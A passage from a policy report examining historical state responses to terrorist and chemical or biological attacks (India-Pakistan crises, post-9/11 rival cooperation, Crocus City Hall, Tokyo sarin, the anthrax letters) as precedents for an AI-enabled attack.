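| Britain | Lawful, but only against an actual or imminent attack |
| France | Terrorist groups can commit armed attacks; in 2019 France had accepted this only for groups that resembled a state |
| Russia | If the host is fighting the group and open to cooperation, the attacked state must seek its consent |
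| India | Lawful if the group attacks repeatedly and the host is unwilling to act and supports it; whether all these conditions must hold is unclear |
| China | Lawful only with the host's consent |

Washington and Beijing would therefore start from opposite legal positions if the United States struck attackers in a third country without that country's consent. China could still say little, as many governments did in the first year of bombing in Syria.

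Much of the legal criticism of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine concerns host states that try to stop armed groups but fail. Corten argues that the doctrine turns a duty to make reasonable efforts into a duty to succeed. In a case between Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice found that failing to stop rebels in remote areas was not the same as tolerating them. *Challenging the "Unwilling or Unable" Test* notes that Western leaders often call their own fight against terrorism long and difficult, and raises the question of whether that would make their countries lawful targets too.

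One reply is that self-defence does not depend on the host state's guilt. Ruys (2019), in *Unable or Unwilling*, notes that many states now accept a right of self-defence against armed groups that no state controls, so the number of states that endorse the phrase "unable or unwilling" is only partly relevant. *Self-defence and non-state actors* argues that self-defence can excuse incidental violations of the host state's sovereignty. Ohlin (2022) concedes more to the critics, arguing that a state that is unwilling to act shares some blame, which helps to justify intervention, but a state that is merely unable does not. Force against an unable state may be a rare case in which both sides have an equal right to fight.

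Critics also object that the attacked state judges whether its own use of force is justified. Brunnée and Toope call the standard unreviewable. Noam Lubell, whom they quote, argues that it adds a limit because force must be a last resort. His argument holds only if someone checks whether states respect that limit, and the Council rarely does. In its position paper, in Márdero Jiménez (2025), *Identical letters dated 10 January 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires*, Mexico counts at least 78 claims of self-defence since 2021. Mexico adds that a few states, all of which have invoked the doctrine, have kept the subject off the agenda of the UN committee that could discuss it.

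Recent strikes have strengthened the critics' case. In September 2025 Israel bombed Hamas leaders in Qatar, which was mediating between Israel and Hamas. In Just Security's *Striking Hamas in Qatar*, a lawyer who has defended the doctrine for over two decades was not convinced that the strike stayed within its limits. In March 2026 Pakistani jets hit a drug rehabilitation centre in Kabul, killing at least 143 people. Fordham International Law Journal's *Switched Sides* notes that Pakistan sent the Security Council no letter of self-defence, and that it had spent years condemning American drone strikes on its own soil. A government's view of the doctrine apparently depends on whether it is carrying out the strikes or being struck.

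### India and Pakistan

India has repeatedly had to choose between force and restraint against Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and denies responsibility for the attacks. The death tolls below exclude the attackers.

| Attack | Deaths | Whom India blamed | India's military action | Outside powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament in Delhi, December 2001 | 9 | Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, both based in Pakistan | Mobilised within days; no strike | The United States and Britain pressed both sides to hold back |
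| Mumbai, November 2008 | 166 | Lashkar-e-Taiba | None | The United States helped investigate and urged restraint |
| Pulwama, February 2019 | 40 | Jaish-e-Mohammed | Air strike after 12 days | The United States backed India's right to self-defence, then urged calm |
| Pahalgam, April 2025 | 26 | The Resistance Front, which India calls a cover for Lashkar-e-Taiba | Missile and air strikes after 15 days | The United States stood back, then helped arrange a ceasefire |

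In the first crisis, India and Pakistan kept nearly a million troops facing each other for ten months. The risk of war was greatest in May 2002, after gunmen killed more than thirty people at an Indian army camp in Kashmir, many of them soldiers' relatives. An American envoy then obtained a promise from Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, to stop militants crossing into Indian territory, and India did not attack. The United States had strong reasons to prevent a war between them, because it needed Pakistan's help for its own war in Afghanistan and had troops there.

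India had far better evidence after the Mumbai attacks. Police had captured one of the ten gunmen alive, and intelligence services had recorded the attackers' phone calls with their handlers in Pakistan. Within three months, Pakistan admitted that part of the planning had taken place on its soil. Six of the dead were American. India's leaders considered air strikes but decided that these would achieve little and would shift attention from Pakistan's conduct to the risk of nuclear war. Within two weeks of the attacks, China dropped its objection to UN sanctions on a charity tied to Lashkar-e-Taiba. An Indian attack might have made this small concession harder to obtain.

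The 2019 Pulwama suicide bombing led to the first Indian air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory since 1971. Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed the bombing, and India said it had hit the group's training camp near Balakot. Pakistan said the bombs had fallen in a forest. The next day Pakistani aircraft struck back, and Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot. It returned him two days later under pressure from Washington and the Gulf states. That May, after a decade of blocking UN sanctions on the founder of Jaish-e-Mohammed, China dropped its opposition.

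The day after the killings at Pahalgam, where most of the victims were tourists, India suspended a treaty on sharing river water. The Resistance Front claimed responsibility for the attack and then withdrew the claim. Pakistan denied any involvement and offered to join a neutral investigation, which India refused. The Security Council condemned the attack without naming the group, because Pakistan, then an elected member, would not agree to name it.

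On 7 May 2025, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The two countries fought for four days with jets, drones and missiles, and the fighting reached air bases on both sides. By the two governments' own counts, it killed about seventy people, more than twice as many as the gunmen had killed in the Pahalgam attack. Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "none of our business" on the second day, then took part in the phone calls that led to a ceasefire on 10 May. Pakistan used Chinese-made jets, and an Indian general later accused China of giving Pakistan live intelligence.

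Death tolls do not explain when India used force. India took no military action after the deadliest of the four attacks and fought its largest battle after one that killed 26. By 2019, India had more accurate weapons, a prime minister who had promised retaliation, and an American partner that needed Pakistan less. Four cases are too few to show which of these changes mattered most, but they suggest that each strike makes the next one harder to avoid, since a leader who does less than last time looks weak.

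India and Pakistan have remained hostile since their brief war. *One year after their brief war, how close are India and Pakistan* (Bhatnagar, 2026) finds that trust remains low, and *What India’s Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (Outlook India, 2026) describes an Indian government that stresses deterrence and leaves less room for talks. In mid-November 2026, *Pakistan minister likely to visit India between Nov 20-22 for SCO dialogue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported plans for what could be the first visit to India by a Pakistani minister in more than three years.

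### When there is nowhere to strike

In all these cases the attacked state could name a group and locate a target to bomb. Each country it considered attacking was either much weaker, like Afghanistan, or had nuclear weapons, which deterred invasion but not air strikes. The attacked state had usually spent years accusing that country of supporting terrorists, so its officials and public already suspected it.

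These conditions were weaker after the car bombing near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. Six months earlier, Indian officials had said they would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war. But the main suspects were doctors living and working in India, and the government responded with an investigation rather than air strikes. Local attackers do not always rule out force abroad. Most of the men who killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015 were French or Belgian, but Islamic State had directed them from Syria, and France bombed the group's Syrian stronghold two days later. Nobody proposed strikes on Belgium, which was willing and reasonably able to act, and its police searched for suspects in Brussels.

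If the attackers lived in China or Russia, an attacked government, even the United States, would have few military options. Neither country extradites its own citizens, so the attacked government could only ask for a local trial. If the host refused, the attacked government could impose sanctions, publish evidence or damage the attackers' computers. Deeks (2013) extended the "unwilling or unable" test to cyber conflict, which gives lawyers an argument for damaging the computers. This would be much safer than an air strike, but the host might still treat it as an attack on its territory.

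When the attackers are unknown, a state has no lawful target, but its leaders might use force before they find out who was responsible. On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was already asking whether the evidence was good enough to hit Saddam Hussein as well as Osama bin Laden. After an engineered epidemic, months could pass without a suspect, and leaders would be tempted to attack an old enemy with a biology programme.

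The unwilling or unable doctrine would not justify a strike on a country merely because the attackers had downloaded an AI model trained by a company there. Deeks's test concerns the place from which a group operates, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know who uses it.

### Attacks that led to no war

Afghanistan, Iraq and the Indian strikes dominate discussion because they led to war or came close to it, which makes intervention seem more common than it is. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. Most killed few people or nobody, so attacks that killed well over a hundred are a fairer comparison. Many of those also led to no foreign intervention.

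| Attack | Deaths | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Air India Flight 182, 1985 | 329 | Canadian police spent decades on the case and secured one conviction |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 168 | American courts tried the bombers and executed one |
| Bali, 2002 | 202 | Indonesian and Australian police investigated together |
| Madrid, 2004 | More than 190 | Spain tried the suspects, and its new government left Iraq |
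| Beslan, Russia, 2004 | More than 330 | President Putin tightened control over Russia's regions |

These examples are not a random sample, so we cannot estimate the odds of intervention from them. Several were domestic attacks, which rarely give a country reason to invade another. But Sikh militants planned the Air India bombing in Canada, and India did not threaten Canada with force. Three of the September 11 hijacker pilots had lived in Hamburg, and the United States left their German associates to the German courts.

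The response to the 2002 Bali bombings is perhaps the closest example of what a prudent government would hope for after an AI-enabled attack abroad. The bombs killed 88 Australians, and Australia's armed forces were far more modern than Indonesia's, but Australia offered police and forensic experts. Indonesia accepted, and within weeks their joint team had arrested one of the bombers. Because Indonesia consented, Australia never had to decide whether its neighbour was unwilling or unable to deal with the attackers itself.

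## Whether terrorism has drawn rival powers together

Indonesia and Australia were not rivals, so Indonesia risked little by letting in Australian police. The United States, Russia and China had more to lose by helping one another, but they did so for a while after September 2001. In January 2002 President Bush told Congress that "a common danger is erasing old rivalries" and named Russia, China and India as partners. The rivalries returned within a few years, though some of the cooperation survived.

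### Russia's help and the quarrels that followed

Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to phone Bush after the September 11 attacks, but his government was divided over how to respond. McFaul (2001), in *U.S.-Russia Relations After September 11, 2001*, told Congress that several senior Russian officials, including the defence minister, had spoken openly against military cooperation. After meeting his advisers and talking to Bush, Putin announced five measures on 24 September. Russia would share intelligence, open its airspace to humanitarian flights, help arrange similar access over Central Asia, join search and rescue missions, and send more aid and arms to the Afghan forces fighting the Taliban. Russia was also fighting separatists in Chechnya, and Putin had been telling Washington for two years that the two countries faced a common enemy. Two days after his announcement, the White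 House called on Chechnya's leaders to cut all contact with Osama bin Laden's network.

McFaul thought the chance of a new relationship between Russia and the West had "never been greater" and suggested 2017 as a target date for Russia to join NATO. By 2017 it had annexed Crimea, and NATO was sending troops to the Baltic states to deter Russia.

The United States' most valuable gain was the use of air bases in Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, both former Soviet republics. Paul Kolbe, a former CIA officer, estimates that a cargo flight from Germany to Afghanistan took 13 hours across Central Asia and would have taken two or three days by another route (Kolbe (2021), in *The Global War on Chechnya*). But Brookings' *The impact of September 11 on US-Russian relations* reports that Putin first tried to talk Central Asian leaders out of accepting the Americans, and changed course when he realised he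 could not prevent it.

Opinions differ on how useful Russia's intelligence was. According to Brookings, American officials agreed that Russian information about Kabul, the terrain and the caves had helped the early campaign. Kolbe, however, writes that Britain, Jordan and even Libya gave far more useful intelligence, and that Russia's sharing "declined precipitously" after Kabul fell in November 2001. Neither country had good sources on the other's main target. The Americans sent long analyses, while the Russians wanted leads they could act on and mostly sent material about Chechens. One of Kolbe's colleagues joked that Russia wanted the United States to join a global war on Chechnya, when the Americans were seeking Russian help in a global war on terror.

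A month after the Taliban lost Kabul, Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Russian defences against nuclear missiles. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2001) said September 11 had made "all too clear" that the greatest threats came from terrorists and rogue states. Al-Qaeda had used hijacked airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped. Bush had been in a hurry to leave the treaty before the attacks, as McFaul noted, so September 11 gave him a new argument for leaving.

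Putin's reply was mild. In a statement circulated by Russia's UN ambassador, he called the decision "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia's security and that relations should be maintained (Lavrov, 2001, *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*). The following May the two presidents signed a treaty to cut their nuclear arsenals. They also widened the remit of a joint working group on Afghanistan to cover terrorism elsewhere, including nuclear, biological and chemical terrorism, according to the *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and President Vladimir V. Putin*. In October 2001 they had already promised to cooperate against terrorists who used biological weapons or attacked through cyberspace, in a statement published with *The President's News Conference With President Vladimir Putin of Russia in Shanghai* (2001). On paper, then, the two countries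 agreed in 2001 to work together against both kinds of attack considered in this report.

The partnership did not last long enough to test that promise. Russia opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and resented NATO's admission of the Baltic states in 2004. It also believed the CIA had organised the popular uprisings in Georgia and Ukraine. In July 2005 Russia, China and four Central Asian states asked the coalition to set a deadline for leaving its bases, saying the active phase of the Afghan war was over (Dawn, *SCO seeks deadline for pullout*). Washington rejected the request the next day (RFE/RL, *U.S. Rejects Setting Central Asia Withdrawal Date*, 2005). Uzbekistan expelled the Americans that year, and Kyrgyzstan ended their access in 2014. Kolbe attributes both decisions to Russian pressure, although Uzbekistan was also angry that the United States had criticised its troops for shooting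 protesters in Andijan.

The United States and Russia each thought the other had given too little in return for what it received. According to Brookings, Washington believed it had done its share by removing the Taliban and saying little about Chechnya. Putin wanted recognition as the leader of a great power, a free hand in the former Soviet Union and an end to NATO's eastward expansion. McFaul noted in October 2001 that Putin had not listed what he wanted in return, and warned of a backlash if Russia got nothing. A government that accepts a rival's help after an AI-enabled attack would do well to ask early what the rival wants in return, even if the answer is unwelcome.

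### China and the East Turkestan Islamic Movement

China and the United States were on poor terms in 2001. A Chinese fighter had collided with an American surveillance plane in April, and the two governments were quarrelling over arms sales to Taiwan. On the night of September 11, Bush called the attacks a "great opportunity" to engage Russia and China, according to *U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation* (Kan, 2010), a study for the US Congress.

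China voted for both of the Security Council's September resolutions and offered "unconditional support", but President Jiang Zemin told Tony Blair that a war on terrorism needed conclusive evidence, specific targets, respect for the UN Charter and a role for the Council. No Chinese troops fought in Afghanistan. China did hold regular talks with the United States on terrorism and its financing, share some intelligence, and allow an FBI office in Beijing, which the United States had wanted for years.

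In return, China wanted the United States to treat separatists among the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, as part of the same enemy. An American official visiting Beijing in December 2001 refused to call "East Turkestan" forces terrorists. Eight months later the United States listed one such group, the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM), as a terrorist organisation. Kan found no mention of ETIM by name before 2000, and Chinese officials did not mention it until after September 11. The American official who announced the listing said Washington was grateful for China's support at the Security Council. Another official later insisted the listing was "not a concession". That is hard to believe entirely, since the announcement came 17 days before Bush asked the UN to act on Iraq, and China had a veto on the Security Council.

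But the United States refused to list any other Uighur group and would not hand over the 22 Uighurs it held at Guantanamo Bay, though it reportedly let Chinese interrogators question some of them.

China's defence white papers roughly show how long the warmer relations lasted. The 2000 edition criticised the United States by name, the 2002 edition did not, and the 2004 edition did again. In February 2002 George Tenet, the head of the CIA, told Congress that the attacks had not changed "the fundamentals" of China's approach. The two countries exchanged intelligence for longer, and in 2009 President Obama was still calling for this to continue. Kan concludes that counterterrorism helped to stabilise the relationship but did not transform it.

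In October 2020 the United States revoked one of ETIM's terrorist designations. An official told Radio Free Asia that there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed (*US Drops ETIM From Terror List, Weakening China's Pretext For Xinjiang Crackdown*). China accused the United States of double standards (Liu, *China accuses US of double standards as it drops ETIM from terrorism*). The State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020* said that China had detained more than a million people in Xinjiang and had used counterterrorism as a pretext for genocide.

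The State Department kept ETIM on a separate sanctions list after the decision, although headlines suggested that it had been removed from every American terrorist list. The department did so to comply with the UN listing, which the United States and China had jointly requested in 2002. The legally binding UN listing therefore outlasted the goodwill that produced it. That should encourage supporters of a Security Council resolution on AI, but also caution them, because the listing had given China an international excuse for repression and the United States could not withdraw it alone.

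### Warnings between adversaries

Rivals have continued to pass on warnings about particular plots, even when they agreed about little else.

| Warning | What followed |
|---|---|
| Russia to the United States, 2011: Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a Boston resident, had become an extremist | The FBI interviewed him and closed the case; he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 |
| United States to Russia, December 2017: a plot in St Petersburg | Russia arrested the suspects, and Putin phoned President Trump to thank him |
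| United States to Russia, December 2019: another planned attack on Russian soil | Russia arrested two suspects and thanked the United States |
| United States to Iran, January 2024: a plot by Islamic State's Afghan branch, ISIS-K | Two suicide bombers killed more than 90 people in the city of Kerman |
| United States to Russia, March 2024: a plot by ISIS-K in Moscow | Gunmen killed 150 people at Crocus City Hall |

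The American warnings follow a policy called the "duty to warn", which directs intelligence agencies to alert the intended victims of a planned killing. PolitiFact's *Warning to Russia about a terror attack* notes that the policy applies to adversaries too. A warning can expose the spy or the wiretap behind it, as Sun Journal points out, but it does not make the rival stronger in any lasting way, and it may protect the sender's own citizens. In Grieco's terms, the gap between the two sides' gains is small, so helping is acceptable even to a government that worries about falling behind.

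Iran and the United States are the clearest case of rivals helping each other against terrorism without becoming friendlier. In December 2001, Iranian diplomats helped the United States form a new Afghan government at a conference in Bonn. Eight weeks later, President Bush placed Iran in an "axis of evil" in a speech that also welcomed the end of old rivalries. The two countries were close to open conflict when Washington warned Iran about ISIS-K in 2024. After the bombing that followed, an adviser to Iran's president blamed the United States and Israel, but Islamic State claimed responsibility the next day.

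### The Crocus City Hall attack

On 6 March 2024 American officials told Russia's security service, the FSB, that ISIS-K was planning an attack in Moscow. The next day the US embassy publicly advised Americans to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for 48 hours. US officials later said in *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack* that the private warning had named Crocus City Hall as a possible target. The head of the FSB, Alexander Bortnikov, described the information as only "general", according to The Kyiv Independent's *FSB chief claims US warnings about terrorist attack in Russia were only*. Both sides had a motive to misrepresent the warning, since American officials wanted credit for it and Bortnikov had to explain why the FSB had not prevented the attack.

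Russia does not seem to have ignored the warning at first. On 7 March the FSB announced that it had stopped an Islamic State attack on a Moscow synagogue, which Newsweek's *Putin Faces Fresh Embarrassment Over Terror Failure* treats as a sign that Russia took the threat seriously. The 48 hours then passed without an attack on any concert. On 19 March Putin told FSB chiefs that the American statements were "outright blackmail" meant to "intimidate and destabilize our society", according to The Moscow Times' *What Was Putin Doing During the Moscow Concert Hall Attack* (2024).

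Three days later four gunmen, all citizens of Tajikistan, walked into the hall before a rock concert, shot at the audience and set the building on fire. They killed 150 people and wounded more than 600, according to *Russia jails 15 men for life over concert hall terror attack* (Zuchrinata, 2026). The fire caused almost half of the deaths, and several of the hall's emergency exits were locked.

Islamic State claimed the attack that night. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Blame game* (2024), Putin said the next day that someone on the Ukrainian side had prepared a "window" for the gunmen to cross the border, and he likened them to Nazis. On 25 March he accepted that radical Islamists had carried out the attack but asked who had ordered it. The next day Bortnikov said he believed the United States, Britain and Ukraine were behind it. Ukraine denied any involvement. Social media users cited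 the American warning as "proof" that the United States was guilty.

Meduza's *Punishing the Crocus perpetrators* (2026) reports that the accusation against Ukraine entered the case file about a year after the attack. The only public support for it came from the gunmen, whom their captors had brutally beaten. One of them testified that a handler known as "Saifullo" had first appealed to the interests of Muslims and later admitted that a Ukrainian state body had ordered the attack. Investigators have not publicly established who Saifullo is or that he exists. The court heard the case behind closed doors and in March 2026 sentenced 15 men to life in prison and four others to between 19 and 23 years. Lenta.ru's *Участники процесса о теракте в «Крокусе» обжаловали приговор* (2026) reported that appeals reached a higher military court in November.

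An American court convicted an Afghan member of ISIS-K, Mohammad Sharifullah, of supporting terrorism. Prosecutors said that, among other acts, he had sent the Crocus attackers instructions on using their rifles. He was sentenced to 20 years in September 2026, according to The Insider's *U.S. sentences militant who instructed terrorists in Moscow's 2024 Crocus City Hall* (2026). The American and Russian governments have thus prosecuted men for the same attack while giving different accounts of who was behind it. They might have swapped witnesses if relations had been better.

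Russia had unusually good evidence about the Crocus attack, with an advance warning, a prompt claim of responsibility and four gunmen captured alive, but it still blamed Ukraine, with which it was at war. Investigators of an engineered epidemic might have none of these kinds of evidence. If an American AI company warned Russian or Chinese police that a user was planning an attack, the police might act on the warning, but their country's leaders could later cite it as evidence that the company or the US government had been involved.

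Russia's response also strained its ties with friendlier governments in Central Asia, which had no part in the attack. Russia tightened its laws on migrants, and citizens of those countries work in Russia.

### Terrorism between rivals in the statistics

Political scientists have found that rivalry and terrorism tend to go together. Findley, Piazza and Young (2012), in *Games Rivals Play*, analysed pairs of countries, counting attacks on India from Pakistan separately from attacks on Pakistan from India. They included only politically relevant pairs, usually neighbours or pairs with a major power. By every measure they used, rivalry reliably predicted more transnational terrorism, and it explained "a great deal" of the variation. Conrad (2011), in *Interstate Rivalry and Terrorism*, found that countries in ongoing rivalries suffer more attacks than others. He argued that such a pattern can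 be indirect evidence of state sponsorship, which governments hide too well for anyone to count.

These findings give leaders reasonable grounds to suspect a rival after an attack, but they do not prove the suspicion right in any one case. They may be a less reliable guide after a biological attack, because a state that arms a few gunmen can expect the damage to stay in the other country, while a state that supplies a contagious pathogen cannot. It is also unclear whether rivals sponsor terrorism, attacks turn neighbours into rivals, or a territorial dispute such as the one over Kashmir produces both.

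Neither study measures what rivals do after an attack. *Terrorism, Dynamic Commitment Problems, and Military Conflict* comes closer by asking why terrorism, which does far less damage than war, sometimes leads to war between states. It proposes that a state may attack early to stop a terrorist group from consolidating its hold on important territory, or that a rival may see the victim as weak and use the violence as cover for taking some of its land. The study tests these ideas on pairs of African countries from 1990 to 2006. Neither explanation fits the United States and China well, though either country might be strongly tempted to take advantage while the other's hospitals or power stations were out of action.

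The size of the attack is a bigger problem for all such research. The average epidemic implied by GovAI's estimates would kill more than 450 times as many people as September 11, the deadliest terrorist attack on record. Researchers can extend a statistical trend that far, but they have no observations to check it against. Governments might respond to a million deaths as they do to a hundred, only more strongly, or they might do something they have never done before.

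### A common enemy or a dominant America

One explanation for the cooperation in 2001 is that a common enemy brings rivals together for as long as they need each other to defeat it. Brookings takes this view and compares the partnership against the Taliban with the alliance against Hitler. Another explanation is that governments aligned themselves with the United States because it was by far the strongest country and had just been attacked. If so, the same attack on a weaker country would have brought little more than condolences.

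The bases in Central Asia support the second explanation, since Putin accepted them only after he had failed to keep them out. Kan also lists American power among the reasons China was helpful. Attacks on Russia have not drawn rival powers together in a comparable way. After the Beslan school siege in 2004, Putin suggested that foreigners who feared a nuclear-armed Russia were helping the terrorists, and after the Crocus attack he accused Ukraine. However, those attacks killed hundreds of people rather than thousands, so the difference could be due to the death toll rather than the victim's power.

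American dominance cannot explain everything either. Russia cut back its intelligence sharing when Kabul fell, even though American power was then near its height. One would expect this if the common enemy had been holding the partnership together. The United States also warned Iran and Russia of terrorist attacks in 2024, although neither could demand a warning.

Both explanations also overstate the effect of September 11. Putin had been urging Western leaders to join a campaign against terrorism since 2000, according to Brookings' *Putin and Bush in Common Cause*. In June 2001 he proposed closer intelligence sharing to Bush and raised the threat from Taliban-run Afghanistan, according to the Arms Control Association. The attacks made it easier for him to carry out a policy he already favoured, just as they helped Bush to leave the ABM Treaty. Birkland's finding about ready-made proposals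 seems to apply to foreign policy too, so rivals' plans before an AI-enabled attack may predict their behaviour better than the attack itself.

Rivals' willingness to help also depended on what they had to give up. They gave warnings, votes and some intelligence fairly readily, because doing so required little sacrifice and served a common purpose. They gave up things of strategic value, such as exclusive influence over Central Asia, only when the United States was strong enough to take them anyway, and they tried to recover them as soon as they could. After an AI-enabled attack, Washington could reasonably hope that Beijing would pass on a suspect's name, but it should not expect Beijing to give American investigators access to a Chinese AI company's computers, and it no longer has the power to force Beijing to do so.

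Kolbe doubted in 2021 that serious intelligence cooperation between the United States and Russia would revive without another attack on the scale of September 11. An attack that started a deadly epidemic could reach that scale, and unlike the September 11 attacks, it would directly endanger people in Russia and China. Even that shared danger might not bring cooperation, since the United States and China spent much of 2020 blaming each other for COVID-19, which endangered both.

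## Responses to chemical and biological attacks

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, and in 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. These are the closest precedents for a deliberate mass-casualty release, but together they killed fewer than twenty people. They are therefore better evidence of how governments investigate and negotiate after such an attack than of how they would react to hundreds or thousands of deaths. COVID-19 killed far more people, but it may have begun with an animal or a laboratory accident, and few governments treat it as an attack.

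### The Tokyo subway attack

Aum members released sarin on three subway lines during the morning rush hour of 20 March 1995. Twelve people died at first, and later deaths raised the toll to 14. Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, report at least 5,000 injuries, though stricter counts are about 1,000. They note that the cult turned to sarin after its attempts to use anthrax failed.

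Aum had used sarin before the Tokyo attack, killing seven people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. Police and newspapers had suspected a local man whose wife was among the poisoned. After the Tokyo attack, 2,000 officers searched Aum's centres and arrested more than 200 members in eight weeks, according to Mullins in *The Political and Legal Response to Aum-Related Violence in Japan*.

Japan's parliament passed a law on chemical weapons 16 days after the sarin attack. The law was written to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty that bans such weapons and provides for inspections, so officials had probably been preparing it for some time. The government brought the controls on sarin into force in May 1995 without waiting for the treaty to take effect, and ratified the treaty that September, according to *Chemical Weapons* by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.

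Politicians also used the attack for other purposes. In December 1995 parliament tightened supervision of all religious organisations. Mullins reports that many observers believed the Liberal Democratic Party mainly wanted to weaken Soka Gakkai, a large Buddhist movement that supported the opposition.

Japan was more restrained towards Aum itself. A court revoked its status as a religious corporation, which ended its tax advantages, but members could still worship and run businesses. The government's security agency then asked an independent commission to outlaw the group under a 1952 law against subversion. The commission unanimously refused in January 1997 because it saw too little evidence of future danger (The Japan Times, *Commission preserves Aum Shinrikyo from ban*, 1997). Parliament chose surveillance instead in 1999. Membership in Japan fell from 11,400 in 1995 to about 1,650 in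 2021, according to Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency.

Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway caused no international crisis, although the group had foreign connections that a hostile government could have exploited. It had bought a helicopter in Russia and, by most estimates, had more followers there than in Japan. Japan did not hold Russia responsible. Police had suspects and physical evidence within days, and the group's leaders were Japanese, so there was little room for rival accounts of who had done it.

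### The American vote on chemical weapons

The United States had signed the CWC in January 1993, but the Senate had not approved it when Aum attacked. *Marking 30 Years since the Tokyo Subway Attack* (Ahmed, 2025) says the attack "underscored the urgency" of the treaty. The Senate nevertheless did not vote until 25 months after the attack. The White House had withdrawn the treaty in September 1996 because it expected to lose.

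Supporters and opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention both cited the Tokyo attack. On its second anniversary, Clinton argued in *Statement on the Anniversary of the Sarin Gas Attack in Tokyo, Japan* (1997) that the treaty would destroy stockpiles terrorists might steal from, make the ingredients harder to buy, and give the police new powers. Opponents replied that Aum had made its own sarin. A Wall Street Journal editorial that a senator entered into the Congressional Record (1997) pointed out that the treaty's inspectors would visit chemical companies, not "religious cults that decide to cook up some sarin in the back office".

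The opponents were largely right about inspections, but they overlooked the national laws the treaty requires. Before April 1995, Japan had no law specifically against making sarin, which made it harder for police to act against Aum.

A deadline finally forced the US Senate to vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention. In October 1996, Hungary became the 65th country to ratify the treaty, so it would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) credits this date with focusing the White House's attention. American chemical companies would have faced trade restrictions if the United States had stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before the deadline.

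When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it attached 28 conditions, one of which forbids inspectors to take samples out of the United States. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon warned that China, Russia and Iran would probably copy this condition. If they did, investigators of an alleged attack might have to rely on tests done in the suspected country.

### The anthrax letters

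The first anthrax letters were postmarked 18 September 2001, a week after al-Qaeda's attacks. Twenty-two people fell ill, five of them died, and about 32,000 people began taking antibiotics as a precaution, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). One Senate office building stayed closed for three months, and a postal centre in Washington stayed closed for more than two years.

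The letters praised Allah and threatened America and Israel, and suspicion soon fell on Iraq as well as al-Qaeda. In mid-October, Matsumoto reported in *Anthrax Evidence Points to State Sponsor* (2001) that leading American scientists were coming to believe only a government could have supplied the expertise. Later that month ABC News reported that tests had found bentonite, a clay that helps spores float, and called it a trademark of Saddam Hussein's weapons programme. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs reported that a White House official had dismissed the finding as "an opinionated analysis", but itself argued that Iraq could still have supplied the anthrax. Hans von Sponeck, who had run the UN's humanitarian programme in Iraq, warned in Democracy Now!'s *Bush Administration Raises Prospect of Attack* (2001) that blaming Iraq on an assumption was "playing with fire".

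The bentonite report was false, as Salon's *The unresolved story of ABC News' false Saddam-anthrax reports* (2007) complained. The National Research Council found no evidence that anyone had added a silicon-based substance, such as bentonite, to help the spores spread. By the summer of 2002 the FBI was looking at 20 to 30 scientists with the necessary knowledge and opportunity. Yet in his February 2003 speech on Iraq, Colin Powell held up a small vial and recalled how less than a teaspoon of anthrax had shut down the Senate. He used the letters to make Iraq's missing anthrax more frightening, though he did not accuse Iraq of sending them.

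The FBI spent 600,000 hours investigating the 2001 anthrax letters and interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses. In August 2002 the attorney general publicly named Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist, as a "person of interest". Hatfill was innocent, and in 2008 the government paid him $5.82 million. In July that year Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, killed himself as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that Ivins had acted alone.

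### What the laboratory evidence could prove

The scientific case against Ivins had four steps:

1. Scientists identified the bacteria in the letters as the Ames strain, which came from a Texas cow in 1981 and had since spread to laboratories in several countries.
2. They grew the spores on plates and noticed a few colonies that looked unusual. They traced the differences to genetic mutations and developed tests for four of these.
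3. The FBI collected 1,070 samples of the Ames strain from 20 laboratories and tested them for the same mutations.
4. The results led investigators to a flask called RMR-1029 that Ivins kept at Fort Detrick.

The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed this work at the FBI's request and concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It found that the results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, and that the Justice Department had overstated the link. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. Laboratories had not all prepared their samples in the same way, and scientists had not done enough to establish how reliable the tests were. Even if the letters' spores descended from the flask, someone must have grown a new batch, which could have taken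 from two or three days to several months.

The review did not clear Ivins. The committee had no mandate to judge guilt, and the FBI had other evidence, including his unexplained late nights in the laboratory. Many of his colleagues still doubted his guilt, and the case never went to trial.

This was also an unusually favourable case for investigators. They had the envelopes, the powder and a strain held by only 20 laboratories. Seventeen were in the United States, where the FBI could subpoena samples, and the other three were in Canada, Sweden and Britain. The FBI could not have compelled a laboratory in Russia or China to provide samples.

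### Why the letters did not rescue the biological treaty

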